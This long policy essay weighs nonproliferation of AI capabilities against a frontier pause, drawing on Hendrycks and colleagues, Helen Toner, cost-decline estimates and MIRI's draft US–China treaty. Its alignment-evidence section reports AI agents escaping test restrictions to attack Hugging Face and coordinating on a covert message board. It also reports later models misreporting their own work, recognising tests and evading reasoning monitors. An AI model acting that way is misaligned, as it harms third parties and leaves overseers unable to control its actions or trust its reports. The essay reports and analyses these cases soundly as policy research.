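# Nonproliferation of AI capabilities as an alternative to pausing frontier development

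## Why easy alignment would move the danger from the frontier to diffusion

Nonproliferation of AI capabilities, a term borrowed from arms control, is a family of policies that aim to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people and states that do not yet have them. In AI policy, it competes with the idea of a frontier pause. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the work of building the next ones. A frontier pause halts or caps that work, and a company may adopt one voluntarily or a government may impose one by law. Nonproliferation lets the work continue but restricts who gets the results.

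Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests and receive only the answers. A capability can spread when a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. It can also spread when a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, or develops the same ability independently. Diffusion is the spread of a capability by any of these routes.

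Three measures recur in proposals to slow diffusion. Chip controls limit who can buy the processors that advanced models need, mostly through export controls, which are laws that require government permission to transfer items, software or technology to a foreign person or place. Weight security protects the files containing a model's weights from spies, thieves and disloyal staff. Open-weight limits would stop developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, because nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

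Whether these instruments could replace a pause depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend. An operator is whoever runs the system and gives it instructions. Easy alignment is the assumption that ordinary effort is enough to make even advanced AI reliably do what its operators intend.

### The argument and its premises

With easy alignment as the starting point, the case for shifting restraint from the frontier to diffusion goes as follows:

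1. Aligned models do what their operators want.
2. Some operators want mass harm.
3. The number of operators grows as a capability spreads.
4. So expected harm depends on who holds a capability more than on how advanced the best model is.

The first premise uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that a model reliably follows instructions. Such a model will follow a terrorist's instructions too, unless its developer has trained it to refuse, and someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Alignment in this sense does nothing to prevent misuse, and it makes the model more useful to people who misuse it.

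To see how the second and third premises combine, suppose that one operator in 100,000 (an invented figure) would use a certain capability to kill on a large scale. If five companies hold the capability, the expected number of attackers is 0.00005, or about a one in 20,000 chance that there is any attacker. If ten million people hold it, the expected number is 100, even though the model is no more advanced. Nobody knows the real share, and companies differ from a random sample of the public, but for any given share, the expected number of attackers rises in proportion to the number of operators.

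In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a longer version of the same reasoning, which she takes from discussions among people who work on AI safety. Her version adds that society cannot currently reliably prevent attacks on critical infrastructure or attacks with new biological weapons, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. The four premises above omit this step, but the argument depends heavily on it, because a hundred attackers with a capable model would matter far less if power companies could repel any intrusion and health services could contain any outbreak. Toner accepts the reasoning up to this point and rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the answer, mainly because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time.

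*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known statement of the nonproliferation side. It argues that governments see AI as a means to military dominance and that voluntary industry pauses cannot change this. It calls for states to cooperate in keeping weaponizable AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states. But it does not assume that alignment is easy. It lists loss of control over AI systems as a separate threat, alongside rival states and rogue actors, and relies partly on deterrence between great powers to deal with it. The four-premise argument is therefore simpler than the position of its most likely supporters.

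Hendrycks and his co-authors also give a reason to doubt premise 4 even if alignment is easy. They write that a state that builds a highly capable AI and keeps full control of it directly threatens the survival of its peers. In this case, the danger comes from one government having an obedient system far ahead of everyone else's. Limiting the number of holders gives no protection against this and could make it worse by preserving the lead. When alignment is easy, the danger from terrorists comes from diffusion, but much of the danger from states still comes from the frontier.

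### How the conclusion changes if alignment is hard

If alignment is not easy, the operator's intentions no longer determine what the system does. A company may have no wish to hurt anyone, guard its weights perfectly, sell nothing to terrorists, and still lose control of its own system. A single frontier developer could then cause a catastrophe, and the more capable the system, the more damage it can do before anyone stops it.

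Nonproliferation still has some value in that world. Take five developers, each with a 10% chance of losing control of a system able to cause a catastrophe, and suppose for simplicity that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If chip controls and weight security cut the number of developers to one, the chance falls to 10%. It cannot fall further by that method, because the remaining 10% belongs to the developer whom the rules permit to continue. Only better alignment, tighter control or a decision not to build the system would lower it, and the last of these is what advocates of a frontier pause have in mind. (A pause would also delay diffusion, since a capability cannot spread before somebody has built it.)

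The argument for nonproliferation in place of a pause is thus that if alignment is easy, restraint should focus on who holds dangerous capabilities. It contains no reason to believe that alignment is easy, and Toner states that her discussion of misuse does not cover the risk of AI takeover. Ordinary effort might also be enough to align one generation of models but not the next, in which case a policy suited to today's systems could be badly wrong for their successors.

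### Evidence on misuse

Premises 2 and 3 create a serious danger only if AI gives malicious people an ability they would otherwise lack. The most direct test of this in biology so far is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. The tasks together modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a stand-in virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. No one taught the participants any methods or told them which materials to pick.

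Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). So few people finished that this is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

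Participants with AI did, however, make somewhat more partial progress. They had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the rest.

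The trial is mildly reassuring about the diffusion of mid-2025 models to untrained people. Premise 3 concerns the number of operators, and a person without laboratory skills may be unable to do much with a capable model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. They did not test trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since August 2025. But a real attacker would also have to acquire materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

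Computer attacks involve no manual skill, so a model can carry out every step itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

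A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). This checkpoint took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, so the increase in network takeovers reflects a change in the model and not an easier test.

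These attacks were on easy targets. AISI told the model to attack, started it inside the network, used no active defenders and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to them, and leaves open how it would perform against good defences. OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about its own model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that the model, if suitably equipped, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them, with no human directing the steps. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that obliges it to add safeguards.

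There are also early signs of the spread that premise 3 describes. In the May tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score that Anthropic's model had achieved in April. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, but a second company had evidently reached about the same level within weeks, without needing to steal weights. AISI expects that access to capabilities now under control "may diffuse over time". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, considers the risk to critical infrastructure more serious because of the rise of adversarial distillation, in which outsiders copy a model's abilities against its owner's wishes. None of this evidence yet shows a terrorist group with such a model. Toner infers from the existence of such groups that someone will try, which seems fair, but nobody knows how many would.

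### Evidence on alignment

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed the attack. OpenAI was running internal evaluations on ExploitGym, a published test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through flaws in a shared software service, which they also turned into a message board. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

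Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. The two groups took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour and excluded its safeguards.

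The agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and even behaved with some caution. OpenAI nonetheless classes the behaviour as misalignment and traces it to several habits, including reward hacking (earning reward by means the trainers did not intend) and persistence with hopeless tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside their assignment, then carried on after another agent told them to go ahead, while a few declined to take part.

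This episode is a close, small-scale example of the hard-alignment case. The operator had a legitimate purpose and the main model was for internal research only, so no capability had spread to anyone. Chip controls, weight security and limits on open weights would not have stopped the agents from doing what they did.

Someone who believes in easy alignment can answer that OpenAI had not made the ordinary effort. The company ran the test under reduced safeguards. It later found that its standard ChatGPT software and instructions can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and that its existing system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several occasions when the company failed to act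 on evidence that models were escaping their test environments. The reply has some force, but monitoring catches a misaligned model without making it aligned, and the premise depends on the effort that leading developers actually make. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In the same account, it predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities and that people may use them for deliberate attacks, which gives the nonproliferation side some support.

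OpenAI then built a test from the incident to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. This is the episode's best evidence for easy alignment, because it suggests that a developer who notices a fault can train it away within weeks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulation. Training against one kind of overreach apparently did not remove the others.

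OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports higher levels of deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. A model that gives up less readily on difficult work is more useful, but by Mint's account OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized action. The July agents had already shown that risk. Holding the model back counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company found the fault before any customer used the model. But the episode is poor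 support for the idea that ordinary effort reliably produces alignment, because one of the best-funded developers in the world made a model that was worse in this respect than the one before.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the version it replaced, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the company's safety documentation, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. The blogger adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, which makes its 0% less reassuring,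 because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. A government that relied on premise 1 would need a way to notice when the premise had stopped being true, and developers' own test scores are becoming less dependable for that purpose.

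## The 2025 proposal to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and Helen Toner's objection

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the nonproliferation plan introduced above, appeared in March 2025. Of its three authors, Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers of advanced AI largely by who would cause them. They propose deterrence against rival states and nonproliferation against terrorists. (A third part of the strategy concerns a state's own economic and military strength.)

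Deterrence here means the threat of sabotage. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres, which should discourage any state from trying. The proposal's name for this arrangement is mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It does little to deter terrorist groups, which have no giant data centres to attack. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), his commentary on the paper, Hendrycks writes that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways but that nobody can robustly deter non-state actors. The remaining option is to deny them the means of attack.

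Hendrycks and colleagues present their proposal as a middle course. They compare policies of low, medium and high control, ranging from unrestricted acceleration to "Pause AI", and recommend the medium option every time. They would also let several responsible states hold weaponizable models, rather than one monopolist or everybody. Even this leading alternative to a pause would restrain some frontier work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it ill-advised at present to attempt an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. They write that any future attempt should take place in a controlled environment and without extreme competitive pressure.

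### Chips, weights and safeguards

The first part of the nonproliferation plan, compute security, treats advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium and chemical weapon precursors. States would keep records of where high-end chips are, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-interest, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material even though the two are rivals.

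They would also build controls into the chips, mostly through firmware, the low-level software that runs on the hardware itself:

- A chip could report its location, which would make it harder to move in secret.
- It could need a fresh cryptographic authorization at regular intervals and stop working without one, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone.
- It could connect only to chips on an approved list, so that smugglers could not easily assemble a large cluster.
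- It could require permission before switching between training models and running them.
- Beyond firmware, manufacturers could fit motion sensors and tamper-evident seals at the end of production, to reveal an attempt to move or open the chip.

The authors want these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They do not expect the features to be unbreakable, and they say that firmware cannot replace export controls.

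The second part, information security, is modeled on the secrecy around nuclear weapon designs and methods for making biological weapons. People with access to such knowledge are vetted and continually monitored. In AI, the sensitive information consists of model weights and research ideas. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* compares the protection that weights need to that of classified intelligence, but the paper's standard is lower than this suggests. It calls for security against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, and describes security against a superpower as implausible.

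Many of the measures for companies are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, automatic screen locks and limiting access to weights to staff who need it for their work. More unusually, companies could declare, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would hesitate to use the weights. Governments would help to vet employees, share intelligence about hackers and require tests of companies' defences. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches the skill of an expert virologist, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

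The third part of the proposal covers safeguards on models the public can use. Companies that synthesize DNA screen their customers to prevent anyone from making dangerous pathogens, and some chemical plants automatically inject a neutralizer if they detect someone extracting a hazardous chemical. An AI company can similarly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Virologists and other researchers with a legitimate need could get fuller access after the company had checked their identity, and would lose it if they abused it. The government would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The proposal favors legal liability over licensing, on the grounds that best practice changes every year and most agencies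 lack the expertise to keep up.

These safeguards depend on the other two parts of the plan. A company can filter requests only if they pass through its servers, and revoking a user's account does not stop them from running a model they have already downloaded. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, discussing the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, argues that once a strong model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse, enforce its safeguards or verify what people use it for. The association concludes that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient.

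Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether the plan is working. A government could count the high-end chips whose location is unknown, and testers could record how many attempts it takes to get past a model's safeguards, or how long a company takes to notice a customer abusing its service. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose contained trials of whether amateurs can make powerful weapons with AI. The 2025 laboratory trial described above, which used a harmless stand-in virus, came close to this. These measures are useful because each could show that the plan is failing. However, none of them tracks the cost of building a dangerous model from scratch, on which Toner's objection depends.

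### Why a fixed ability becomes harder to control

Toner objects to the aim of preventing access indefinitely, which she reads the paper as pursuing, rather than to any of the three parts as such. Her argument starts from two trends. The cost of training the best model in the world rises every year because developers use more chips and data. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, because researchers find more efficient methods and later developers benefit without repeating the early experiments.

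A policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target, such as limiting how many companies can train a model as good as the current leader, moves as the best model improves. A fixed-capability target is defined by one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and that ability gets cheaper to reach over time. Chip controls suit the frontier target fairly well because the best model will probably always need an enormous cluster, but they become less effective against a fixed capability every year.

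Terrorist misuse depends on fixed abilities. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous five years later, even when far better models exist. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to watch for specific capabilities, including expert virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks, and to ignore vaguer milestones such as "artificial general intelligence". That seems a sensible way to recognize danger, but it also makes their plan depend on restricting access to fixed abilities, which gets harder over time.

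To illustrate her objection, Toner imagines that a small nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and still catch a smaller share of weapon-makers. In reality, the requirements for nuclear weapons did not fall this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was "at least somewhat enforceable" because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

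AI chips are a physical bottleneck too, so the nuclear comparison has some value, but the number of chips needed for any particular ability keeps shrinking. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a growing share of the world's chips will have built-in security features as owners replace old ones, which partly offsets the drop in the number needed. But these features help only if a dangerous model needs large numbers of new chips. Once a few dozen older chips are enough, a government would have to find and control hardware that people already own.

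Weight security and the ban on releasing virologist models weaken in a similar way. Securing a model's weights does no good once someone else has trained an equivalent model. The ban is easiest to maintain while only five or ten companies can build such a model. If thousands of companies and universities can, every one of them has to comply, because a single release cannot be undone. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue more broadly, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Toner's argument is more useful for judging a specific policy, because it gives a reason to expect controls to fail and allows a rough estimate of when.

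### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears. If the cost falls by a constant factor *r* each year, it will reach $1 million, a thousandth of the original, after log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*) years. That is about 6.3 years if the cost falls threefold each year, and about 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold.

The same formula gives the time until a training run that once needed 100,000 chips needs only eight, if the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same. Toner uses eight processors in a basement as an example of something that export controls cannot prevent. The formula also gives the delay that a government gains if its controls make training ten times as expensive for outsiders.

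| Yearly fall in cost | From $1 billion to $1 million | From 100,000 chips to 8 | Delay from a tenfold price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 7 months |

The rates come from two analyses of December 2025. The lower end of the range is from Ho and colleagues, and the upper end is from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development. The width of the range, from 3 to 60, shows how uncertain these estimates are. Such estimates compare models' test scores with the computation used to train them, which companies often do not disclose. Developers may also have tuned a small model to do well on the tests. If a cheap model learned from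 the outputs of an expensive one, its training cost leaves out most of what was spent to create the ability. The cost of training a model with expertise in virology may not fall at the same rate as the cost of reaching a given average test score, and any of these rates may change within six years. The figures also assume constant chip prices, so cheaper chips would shorten the times.

At the slowest rate, a government that acted as soon as the capability appeared would have more than six years before the cost of reproducing it fell to $1 million, which is enough time to change a good deal of infrastructure. At the fastest rate, the government might still be debating the legislation when the cost reached that level. The last column suggests that a successful control causes a delay of months or a couple of years, and that keeping the control in force longer doesn't extend the delay.

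Some terrorist groups could afford to spend $1 million. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo may have spent several times that trying to mass-produce anthrax, and failed partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. But such a group would probably not train its own model, since it would also need skilled engineers and good data, and the training run would be only part of the cost. The greater danger at $1 million is that many legitimate developers could afford to build the model and one of them would publish it.

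Someone who downloads a published model pays only to run it, not to train it, and the table doesn't cover the cost of running a model. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, and Toner writes that a task that requires a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. How much this helps an attacker depends on the attack. A would-be bioterrorist who mainly needs expert advice may need only one copy of the model, even if it answers slowly. A hacker may want hundreds of copies working at once, like the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that takes a lot of chips. Compute security could therefore limit the scale of computer attacks for some time after it stops keeping the capability itself out of reach.

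### What to do with the time

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, the main resource is the time before it does. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. It begins when the capability appears at the frontier and the world learns what attackers will soon be able to do, and it ends when the capability is widely available. She wants governments and companies to use this time to make society harder to hurt.

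For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large programme to teach critical infrastructure operators about coming threats and help them rework their defences. Developers would have incentives to build the newest models into widely used security software before attackers had equally capable models. Governments would also plan for recovery from a major attack on the whole economy.

Toner's suggestions for biosecurity start with closer screening of people who order synthetic DNA and other key materials. She would invest in medicines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals, and in the capacity to produce them quickly. She would also stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. Most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and human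 hackers, so much of the money would be well spent even if the AI threat came late or never came.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through limited nonproliferation and better forecasting. She approves of the existing pattern, in which developers keep the strongest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting would let defenders start work before a capability arrives. She believes the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit to novices, which suggests that this forecast was early or that the company's tests exaggerated the practical effect. An early warning is much better than a late one here, but too many early warnings could make governments reluctant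 to fund a response to the next one.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Toner's essay implies. Both want some delay before dangerous models become public, and both want to restrict what terrorists can obtain. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats keeping the capability away from terrorists as the goal, while Toner sees it as a way to gain time, which achieves little if nobody uses that time to build defences. Falling costs support her view, since even at the slowest rate of decline, a capability that cost $1 billion comes within reach of small companies in under a decade.

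### Replies to the objection, and its limits

Toner reports that some supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, say they never meant an indefinite ban. They expect AI to advance so fast that controls would be needed only briefly, and would be content to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. If AI does advance that fast, a short delay may matter most, because a single year could bring defenders much stronger tools or cover most of the dangerous period.

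The table gives this reply some support but also shows a weakness in it. If controls make computation ten times as expensive for outsiders, and training methods improve at the same rate for everyone, the outsiders stay about a factor of ten behind in effective computation however fast the field moves. But faster progress shortens that lead in calendar time, from about two years at the slowest rate to seven months at the fastest. Defences that consist of AI may depend on the size of the lead in computation, in which case rapid progress does them little harm. Other defences take a certain number of months to put in place, such as replacing a power company's control systems or manufacturing a hundred million masks. Fast progress leaves less time for these, even if the controls work just as well.

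Another reply is that the frontier still matters, because defenders can use the best models against attackers who have older ones. Toner's examples are a company using GPT-6 to defend itself against attacks by GPT-5, and scientists using a later Claude model to develop vaccines against viruses designed with an earlier one. She accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the adaptation buffer. It looks more promising for cybersecurity than for disease. A strong model can quickly find a flaw and write a fix, although somebody still has to install it on every vulnerable machine. A vaccine designed in a day would still have to go through trials, manufacture and distribution while people were falling ill.

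This reply also implies that a pause could erode defenders' advantage, since they keep a better model than attackers only if someone continues to build better models. If frontier development stopped while the cost of matching the best models kept falling, attackers would eventually catch up, unless the pause also stopped the research that makes training cheaper. A pause that began before a dangerous ability existed would avoid this problem by delaying the ability.

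Toner does not claim that adaptation will be enough. She writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of attack, economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI all came within a few years. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt, because critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same possibility in arguing against releasing weights, since later improvements can make a model far more capable than it was when its developer tested it. In that case the buffer would end before anyone knew it had begun, and only withholding the model would have helped. This is probably the best argument for being stricter about open weights than Toner suggests.

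Toner's argument leaves aside AI takeover, where she is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work. She regards the adaptation buffer as a variation on how societies have long coped with new tools reaching bad people, but societies have no experience of machines more capable than humans.

Toner's objection does not apply to frontier targets either. She thinks chip export controls could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build the largest clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. She doubts firmware controls would stop terrorists, but with much more technical work, the controls might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

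## MIRI's draft treaty and the voluntary pauses of 2026

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team, the source of the sixtyfold estimate above, published a detailed draft of a US–China agreement on advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would stop work on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

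The draft treaty is a very strict frontier pause, based on the view that alignment is hard. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem in time, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They also concede that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing losses on industry, and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections.

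### The limits on training

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and update the rules. Other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions if needed.

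The central limits concern the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the technical body can halt it if the model shows worrying abilities.
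- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- For models that already exist when the treaty starts, any further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Developers have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could build a more capable successor. A limit on abilities would be more direct than a limit on computation, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also stresses the uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model would need.

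To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The threshold follows from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model in secret, but training an illegal one would take years.

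That protection weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the slowest rate considered above, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²², which 16 chips that nobody has to declare could perform in a week. Toner's objection to fixed-capability targets therefore also applies to limits on computation. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

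For this reason, the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits on computation last.

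### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are the easiest part of the treaty to verify. A site with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites a tenth as large. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100, but the treaty's limit is 16 chips. Governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians to find the smaller clusters. A government that wanted to cheat could deliberately do this work badly.

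New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China's own supply chain is a growing exception.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready the technology is for each measure a halt might need. It gives a high grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and confirming that a chip factory has shut down, because it finds no technical obstacle to them. Measures to define and ban dangerous algorithmic research get a middle grade because they need much more work. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use get the lowest grade, which means that no working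 prototype exists. A measure with a high grade could still fail to detect cheating. Espionage, for example, gets a high grade even though spies often miss things.

Algorithmic research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. The treaty would not require owners to declare these clusters, since its limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

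A researcher working in secret would still eventually have to test ideas on more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. If the researcher used a declared cluster for this, inspectors reviewing the code could notice an unfamiliar method and infer that somebody had broken the rules. These inspections would not catch work done in a secret data centre big enough for both the experiments and the training, which Scher considers the hardest problem in verifying the treaty.

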